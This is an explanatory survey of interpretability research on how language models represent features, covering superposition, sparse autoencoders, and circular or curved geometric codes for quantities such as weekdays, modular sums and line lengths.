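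Some of the first evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that language programs use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. There is also good reason to expect this format, because a neuron begins with a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and can therefore pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

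*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum like the one above. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, a fixed weighted sum of the activations recovers its strength. When both hold, each feature has a writing vector and a reading vector, which can differ. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 1 and happy at strength 2 gives activations of (3, 2). Reading with (1, −1) returns 3 − 2 = 1 for cat, and reading with (0, 1) returns 2 for happy. Both answers are exact even though the writing directions are only 45 degrees apart, because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's writing vector.

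Barez and colleagues distinguish the weak hypothesis that some concepts have linear representations from the strong hypothesis that all do. The weak hypothesis has good support. Linear probes work for many concepts, and adding a direction to a model's activations can steer its behaviour, for instance towards or away from refusing requests. But there are counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, including concepts whose representations look more like curves than directions.

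But a linear probe can fail because it tests for the wrong feature, even when the network does represent features as directions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and found that linear probes did badly at reading whether a square held a black or a white piece. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked well for reading whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. This removed the apparent counterexample, but it also shows why the strong version of the hypothesis is hard to refute, since a defender can always propose a different list of features.

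### Three features in two dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions. A language model presumably needs far more features than that, if only to represent all the people and places it can write about. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training would produce such an arrangement. Their model takes a list of feature strengths $x$, squeezes it into a shorter vector $h$, and tries to recover the list:

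$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Multiplying $h$ by $W^\top$ measures it along each direction, and $b$ is a list of biases. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ of $W^\top W$ is the overlap between the directions for features $i$ and $j$, so it shows how much feature $j$ leaks into the reading of feature $i$.

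Three features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, with $b = 0$. The directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each has an overlap of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

| Input $x$ | Stored vector $h$ | Before the ReLU | Output $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
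| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, because its leakage into the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are active, each subtracts half a unit from the other, so both come back at half strength. All three together cancel out, so that input gets the same vector as an empty one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle for red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon then get the same vector, because salmon is that red plus equal amounts of all three colours, which cancel out.

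Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently present, at strength 1, with probability $p$. If we give two features a dimension each and always guess $p$ for the third, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. The triangle has a squared error of 0.5 when exactly two features are present, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$, and 3 when all three are, which has probability $p^3$. Its expected squared error is therefore $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$.

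The two options have equal error at $p = 1/3$. If each feature appears half the time, the triangle is worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. If each appears 1% of the time, the triangle's error is 0.00015 against 0.0099, or about 65 times smaller. Dropping a feature adds error every time it appears, while packing it in adds error only when features coincide. Rare features almost never coincide, which is why sparsity matters so much to the hypothesis.

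The ReLU matters just as much. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which two features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. A ReLU readout recovers both unless they appear together, so it becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer. The best linear readout never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare they are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the next layer recovers almost perfectly.

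None of this shows that training finds such arrangements, which is what Elhage and colleagues wanted to know. In their synthetic data each feature was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The training error gave some features more weight than others:

$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the model gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and ignored the other three. With sparser data, models began to store extra features, often as pairs pointing in opposite directions. As sparsity rose further, other shapes such as triangles and pentagons appeared. A model without the ReLU never did any of this. It kept the most important features, one per dimension, at every level of sparsity.

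So superposition occurs in trained networks, at least in small ones whose data meets the hypothesis's assumptions. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear which results would carry over to real networks. In their toy model, they chose the features, made them independent and sparse, and trained the network to reproduce them. A language model's features are unknown, and it is trained to predict the next token.

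### How many features fit

Several mathematical papers from 2026 ask how much room superposition provides. The answer depends on $n$, the number of possible features, $k$, the number active at once, and $d$, the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues require that a fixed weighted sum for each feature recover its strength to within a set error, for every combination of up to $k$ active features. They prove that a width of order

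$k^2 \log n$

is enough, and that a width of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$ is necessary. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the required width, but going from a thousand possible features to a million only doubles it. Seen the other way round, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the width.

The upper bound comes from choosing directions at random. In $d$ dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $k$ features active, the total leakage into any reading is at most $k$ times the largest overlap. The leakage therefore stays below an error $\varepsilon$ if every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, which takes a width proportional to $k^2$. The lower bound is harder to prove because the proof must rule out every more efficient arrangement.

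That guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the leakage has the same sign. Usually some is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that a width of order $k \log n$ is enough for a typical input. Suppose there are a million possible features, 20 of them active at a time, and that readings may be off by up to 0.5, which still separates a feature at full strength from an absent one. By Vompa's formula, about 3,100 dimensions are enough for a 99% chance of success on a given input, if there is no other noise. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use needs about 88,000 to guarantee success on every possible set of 20.

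Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for the toy model itself when each feature is either on or off. If the directions are well spread, the model can identify the active features on almost all random inputs when up to about $d/\log n$ are active, but in the worst case only when up to about $\sqrt{d}$ are.

A network whose vectors have a few thousand dimensions could therefore store millions of features and read them back with weighted sums. That removes an obvious objection to the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that any network stores that many. The calculations also assume that the directions overlap little, whereas real features are correlated and training may place related ones in similar directions.

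Storing features is also easier than computing new ones. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks of fixed depth and numerical precision that must be able to compute any one of a large family of logical tasks, such as detecting which pairs of features occur together. With layers of width $d$, these networks can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ outputs, which is more than $d$ but far fewer than exponentially many. The limit applies to the family as a whole, and a particular task may need much less width.

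### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to work backwards and recover the list. Bruno Olshausen and David Field did something similar for photographs in 1996, under the name sparse coding. The usual tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which is a small network with one wide hidden layer. Researchers train it in four steps:

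1. They run a language model on a large amount of text and save the activation vectors $h$ from one place in the model.
2. The encoder turns each vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents: $f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e)$.
3. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, which are the columns of $W_d$: $\hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$.
4. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda(f_1 + f_2 + \dots)$.

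The first term in the last step rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activity of the latents. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers don't specify in advance which features the SAE should find. They name each latent afterwards from the texts that activate it, much as they do with neurons.

Because of the penalty, training favors directions that occur in the data. Suppose the vector (3, 4) comes up often. An SAE with directions along the two axes needs latents of 3 and 4 to reconstruct it, for a penalty of 7λ. One with a direction along (0.6, 0.8) needs a single latent of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Researchers fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the latents any sparser.

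Penalising activity also makes all the latents too small. If one latent ought to have the value 5, the SAE minimises $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. Much of the later work on SAEs began as an attempt to fix this shrinkage.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose SAEs over more powerful algorithms for the same problem, partly because those algorithms might find features that the language model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should have a similar ability to read features. Vompa argues that limiting the encoder to one step may now be too restrictive, because a transformer with many layers could refine its readings over several steps and use features that a one-step encoder misses.

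### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the smallest language model in which single neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

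To compare latents with neurons, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate how interpretable a sample of each was, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't come up with any hypothesis about it. The median for the SAE's latents was 12. This difference did a lot to persuade researchers that neurons were the wrong place to look. But it comes from a single tiny model, and it measures how easy the latents are to understand, not whether they are the model's own units. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of such features.

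They had also tried to prevent polysemanticity by training models whose neurons were rarely active. Even when only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The best-known latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to generate claims that it was the bridge. The direction clearly affects the output in a way that fits its name, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the direction does in ordinary use.

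The largest SAE for that model had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. Inactive or "dead" latents were a general problem at this scale. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4 and found that up to 90% could die without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead latents to reconstruct what the others had missed. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two open models. Its developers warned that many latents probably overlap, so 30 million latents would not mean 30 million distinct features.

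### Sparse autoencoders since 2024

Newer designs mostly change how the SAE selects which latents are active. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input and drop the penalty, so it no longer shrinks their values. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and leave values above it unchanged. Gated SAEs use one calculation to select the active latents and another to set how strongly each one activates. At many places in a model, Gated SAEs reconstruct activations as well as the original design with about half as many active latents, but people in a blinded comparison found the latents of the two designs about equally interpretable.

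Ordinary SAE training also treats all variation in the activations as equally important, whether or not it affects the model's output. Braun and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the output as well. In one case, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, while the new one had two. Scrambling that direction barely affected the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE can therefore devote hundreds of latents to something the model hardly uses, at least at that point in the network.

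An SAE's list of features may also reflect the SAE's settings rather than the model. Critics point out that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents, and that a general latent in a small SAE may split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Peng and colleagues offer an explanation consistent with the features being real. They prove that if a model has a fixed set of basic features, an SAE too small to hold them all should learn the most common ones first, provided it allows a suitable number of active latents. Larger SAEs should keep most of those features and add others.

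The intuition comes from vocabulary. Somebody who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for the pair. But describing a tree by itself would then take two words, one for the pair and one for the missing pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better in a small vocabulary. The formal version is that if features combine freely enough, any smaller list that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries.

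Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% of features also matched across SAEs trained on different kinds of text. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, produced overlaps that were mostly zero and never above 15%.

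This is some of the better evidence that SAEs find structure in the model, because an arbitrary decomposition would be unlikely to keep producing the same directions on different data. But embedding models serve a different purpose from chatbots, and roughly 30% of the smaller SAEs' features did not persist. The agreement also shows only that the directions are stable, not that the model uses them.

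### Polysemantic neurons and the evidence for superposition

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must contribute to several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The simplest case is a rotation, like the one that turned separate lamp and plane detectors into two mixed units without making the features overlap. Training can also mix features by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and that pressure towards sparse activity can keep them there even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

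A polysemantic neuron is sometimes the better solution. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is active in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but must assign equal probability to three tokens in the other situations. Its average error, on the measure used to train language models, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active in two situations, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

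A neuron may also look mixed because an observer has the wrong features in mind. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity $xy = \frac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$. A neuron that helps compute $(x+y)^2$ will respond when either number is large. An observer who treats $x$ and $y$ as the features will call the neuron polysemantic, even though it tracks a single feature, their sum.

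For these reasons, a count of polysemantic neurons is weak evidence for superposition, and researchers have disagreed since autumn 2026 about how polysemantic the neurons of language models are. The success of SAEs is also weak evidence, because, as Barez and colleagues note, such methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Designers choose to give an SAE more latents than the layer has dimensions, so the number of latents is not itself evidence for superposition.

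Direct evidence must show that a network can distinguish more directions than it has dimensions, even though those directions overlap. The final step of a language model comes closest. It scores every possible next token by comparing the last vector with a direction for that token. Vocabularies typically contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, while the vectors have only thousands of dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that in a toy model with strong superposition, error is inversely proportional to width, the number of dimensions. In open language models, the part of the error that depends on width followed nearly the same pattern, with an exponent of 0.91 instead of the predicted 1. But tokens are features supplied by the designers, and the study did not measure the middle layers, where the learned features are.

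For the middle of the network, Shi and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues of the Pythia language models. In early layers, single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons distinguished the compound almost perfectly from other combinations of its words. This result is expected under superposition, because the unrelated responses differ from neuron to neuron and so don't add up as the shared response does. The same result would also occur if each neuron detected some finer feature and the compound had all three. Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

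Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a network, allow a more controlled test. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers in which several classes had to share dimensions, and found that the most effective attacks exploited the overlaps between class directions. When they gave the model as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image-recognising transformers, they found only correlations between attacks and overlaps. In both kinds of network, the "features" were the output classes.

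Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes. This is hard to measure because counting features requires knowing what they are, and the main tool for finding them assumes from the start that they are sparse directions.

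## The case that representations are geometric codes, not detectors

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector as a list of features, each with a direction and a strength. This format suits something like a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, which a text either contains or lacks, better than it suits the hour on a clock face.

Some researchers describe representations as geometric codes, in which a point's position on a manifold (a curve or surface in activation space) encodes a quantity. The network can then calculate with the quantity by moving the point, for example by rotating the curve. If they are right, the claim that features are detectors is wrong for such quantities.

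This view is closer to the previous one than it sounds. Each curve that researchers have found fits into a few dimensions, so a few directions are enough to describe the space containing it. The two views differ on whether any one of those directions means something by itself.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The most completely worked-out example is a small network that does modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, the modulus, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons to add numbers from 0 to 112 with a modulus of 113. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it memorised these and did badly on the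 rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The network does the following:

1. It places each input on a circle by storing $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for the first number, and the same for the second.
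2. It combines the two points using the standard identities for adding angles:

$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$

$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$

3. It scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which it can compute as a weighted sum of the two results from step 2.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies, and the highest total wins.

The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

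Suppose the modulus is 7 and the network has to add 3 and 5. At frequency 1, the number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The identities combine these into (0.62, 0.78), which is exactly the point for 1, the correct answer. The scores are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
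| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Both frequencies give the correct answer a score of 1, but a different set of wrong answers scores close to 1 at each, so adding the scores widens the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones. This matters much more with a modulus of 113, where the answer next to the correct one would score 0.998 at frequency 1. The trained network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five were weighted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

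The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. The weights leading from the neurons to the output consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the neurons' activity along those ten directions, the network's error fell by half. The network did worse than guessing when they removed that part instead. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency, without losing any accuracy.

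A neuron in such a code is easy to mistake for a polysemantic one. For example, a simplified neuron whose activation follows $\cos(2\pi \cdot 52a/113)$ responds most strongly to the inputs 0, 13, 50, 63 and 100, all within 1% of its maximum. These inputs look unrelated in counting order, but the neuron tracks only one thing, the input's position on a circle where 0, 50 and 63 are neighbours.

The weights can still be correctly described as ten features, each with its own direction, but the values along those directions are not strengths. A cosine of −1 doesn't mean that less of something is present than a cosine of 1. A cosine of 0.5 fits two points on the circle, and the sine is needed to distinguish them.

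How far the algorithm generalises is less clear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later studies in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms and the number of frequencies varied a lot between kinds of network. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same kind of trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that had to add numbers shown as pictures. All of these networks learned a task that is circular by definition, so these results show only that training can produce geometric codes.

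### Weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar structures in ordinary language models. Because any two features taken together form something two-dimensional, the paper first defines a feature as reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude illustrate the first case, and dog breeds, of which only one applies at a time, illustrate the second. A circle can't be split in either way. A point's horizontal position narrows its height to two values, so the coordinates are not independent, and most points have a substantial amount of both, so the coordinates do occur together.

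Engels and colleagues grouped a sparse autoencoder's directions by similarity and rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed items arranged in order around a circle. One group showed the days of the week, another the months, and the third the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

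They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average across prompts to remove other information about the original day. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day's almost as well as copying the whole layer from a prompt about that day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

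So these models read the day from its position on a circle. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have the geometry without being able to calculate with it.

Even when the day can be read from a circle, a model may not add days by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The circle of months is present when the model processes the word "August". But the model combines the two inputs at the question's last token in layer 18, and no circle of months appears at that token until layers 22 to 25. In between, the model uses ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

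Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying the intermediate result from the month question into a plain addition problem. This made the model answer 14 and never made a month more likely as the answer. Some errors came from the conversion step. When the model got a month question wrong, the copied result still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

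The sum also has a circular code, but with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. The model represents 14 as 0 on the first circle, 4 on the second, 4 on the third and 14 on the fourth. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. One of the 28 responds to 06:00 and 16:00, and to June when the question is about months, all of which correspond to numbers ending in 6.

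This study supports the geometric view but also shows how easy it is to misapply. The model calculates with circles, but they differ from the ones a plot of its weekday or month vectors would suggest. Feucht and colleagues examined only forward addition in one model, so other models may calculate differently.

### Counting characters in a line

Text in emails, code and scanned documents often breaks at a fixed width. To predict those breaks, a language model must track how many characters are in the current line, although its input is tokens with no lengths attached. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

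When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe on the activations after the first layer still explains 98.5% of the variation in the count, because the curve generally rises along one direction. That direction doesn't capture the rest of the curve's shape, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

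Gurnee and colleagues explain why a curve is a good compromise. If the counts lay along a straight line, a count of 150 would require an enormous activation to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without very large activations or many dimensions.

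A curve also lets the model compare two counts by rotation. The comparison happens in attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head computes one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, and when the dot product of the two is large, the head copies information from that earlier token. Here the current token carries the number of characters so far, and the last line break carries the width of the previous line.

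Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Place a count of $i$ characters at an angle of $2i$ degrees on a circle, and a line width of $k$ at $2k$ degrees. If a head rotates the count by 10 degrees before comparing the two, the dot product is

$\cos(2k - 2i - 10)$

with the angle in degrees. It reaches its maximum when $k - i = 5$, so the head responds most strongly when five characters remain. That happens at character 35 in a 40-character line and at character 95 in a 100-character line, with the same weights in both cases. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising as the line got longer, with no peak near the end.

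The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do roughly this with the real curve. A single head is imprecise (one gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters), so the model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined outputs distinguish the whole range. Later in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can roughly separate words that fit from words that don't.

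Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional space noticeably harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the position on the curve with the average position for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Some heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in the output of a tool for comparing versions of code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose shifted those heads' attention away from the last line break and disrupted the prediction, while most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

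Individual features show part of this geometry. Ten features in a sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, track the character count within a line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Labeling the first "35 to 55 characters into the line" would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the curve or the rotation. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but couldn't tell what distinguished them until they tested them on text with controlled line lengths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in open models and finds that automatically generated labels often missed the features' role in counting.

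### Which item fills which role

Relations cause a different problem for a list of features. If the vector for a sentence were the sum of the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network must somehow bind each word to its role.

Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, called the tensor product representation. Each item, or filler, has a vector $f$, and each role has a vector $r$. Multiplying every number in $f$ by every number in $r$ gives a grid that stands for this filler in this role, and adding up the grids represents the whole structure. Suppose "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), and likewise "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

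$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$

Multiplying each grid by the subject vector recovers its subject. The first grid gives (1, 0), which is cats, and the second gives (0, 1), which is dogs.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn something like this without anyone designing it in. They fitted the formula

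$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$

to a network's own vectors. Here $\otimes$ is the multiplication just described, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result. They then put the formula's output in place of the network's vector and checked whether the network still behaved the same way. It largely did, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven language models. For one of these, GPT-OSS-20b, the tasks covered arithmetic, logic, code and language.

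The method also allows precise edits. In the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

McCoy and colleagues think the network is unlikely to have one direction for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object", as someone who thinks of features as directions might suggest. They argue that giving each pair of word and role its own direction would take too many directions. With 10,000 words and 10 roles, it would take 100,000, while the formula builds every combination from 10,010 vectors. They also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. There would be no reason to expect this if each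 pair had its own unrelated direction.

This is good evidence that the networks combine words and roles systematically. It is weaker evidence for the particular roles, because researchers specify the fillers and roles and only the vectors are learned. It is also consistent with much of the detection claim, since a set of fillers in roles is still a list of what is present, though each entry includes the item's role as well as its identity.

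### Covering a curve with detectors

Defenders of the pattern-detector picture can reasonably reply that any curve can be covered by detectors that each respond to a short stretch of it. If one detector peaks at 40 characters and the next at 50, activations of 0.7 and 0.3 can represent 43. The ten counting features work roughly this way. So do the curve neurons in InceptionV1, which each cover part of the range of orientations, and place cells in animal brains, which each respond when the animal is in a particular spot.

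*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a curve. Ideally, it uses a small group of directions that span the space the curve lies in. The same group is then active everywhere on the curve, with strengths that change smoothly. The SAE can instead shatter the curve by using a separate set of latents for each region. Bhalla and colleagues call the intermediate case dilution, in which many partly redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

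Five designs of sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution, meaning that the latents together reproduced the geometry well but no single one showed it. Individual latents behaved like local detectors. For calendar years, some responded to a particular decade and others to a particular final digit, becoming active once every ten years.

Local detectors can carry all the information in a curve, so the reply works as a description. But finding them in an SAE is weak evidence that the model uses them. Engels and colleagues point out that the sparsity penalty pushes an SAE to represent a circle with many directions that are each active in one place, rather than two that are both active most of the time. The curve neurons are better evidence for local detectors because they are part of the network itself.

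The reply also changes what the strength of a detector's activation means. In the original picture, a stronger activation means that more of the characteristic is present, or that its presence is more certain. In a tiled curve, it means that the value is closer to the one at which the detector responds most strongly, and the relative strengths of several activations indicate the exact value.

### When the two descriptions predict different things

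If the detectors overlap and the network uses their relative strengths, tiling is another way of describing a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues take this view of the counting features. The two descriptions are not equivalent if each detector stands for a separate state and the network doesn't use the stretches between them.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this for the days of the week. Two earlier studies had given some evidence that the circle of days is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the seven days and found that moving an activation along it changed the output smoothly.

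Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B, but at layer 2 instead of near the output. The output changed in steps, with little difference when the activation moved near a day and a rapid change when it moved between days. They suggest that the earlier result was smooth because a change near the output affects the word probabilities almost directly, leaving later layers little chance to pull it towards one day or another.

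They also looked for anything the model might store between the days:

- **Time of day.** Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by about a minute. An equally large change in a direction outside the plane of the circle shifted it by one to two hours. Phrases such as "notably dusty" moved the day's position about as much as phrases about time did.
- **Uncertainty.** When a sentence was undecided between two days, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, instead of moving around it to a point between the two.
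- **Ordinary text.** In nearly 50,000 short excerpts from web pages, the positions for each day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, the days formed seven separate clusters.

Seven states arranged in a circle therefore describe weekdays better than a continuous ring does. Gupta and colleagues note that part of the staircase comes from the probabilities of the day names themselves, though a weaker version remains without them. They also note that days are separate things to begin with, so the result may not carry over to colour or temperature. It probably doesn't carry over to character counts. Probes for the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku are typically off by about five characters, so neighbouring counts blur together, which would be odd if each were a separate state.

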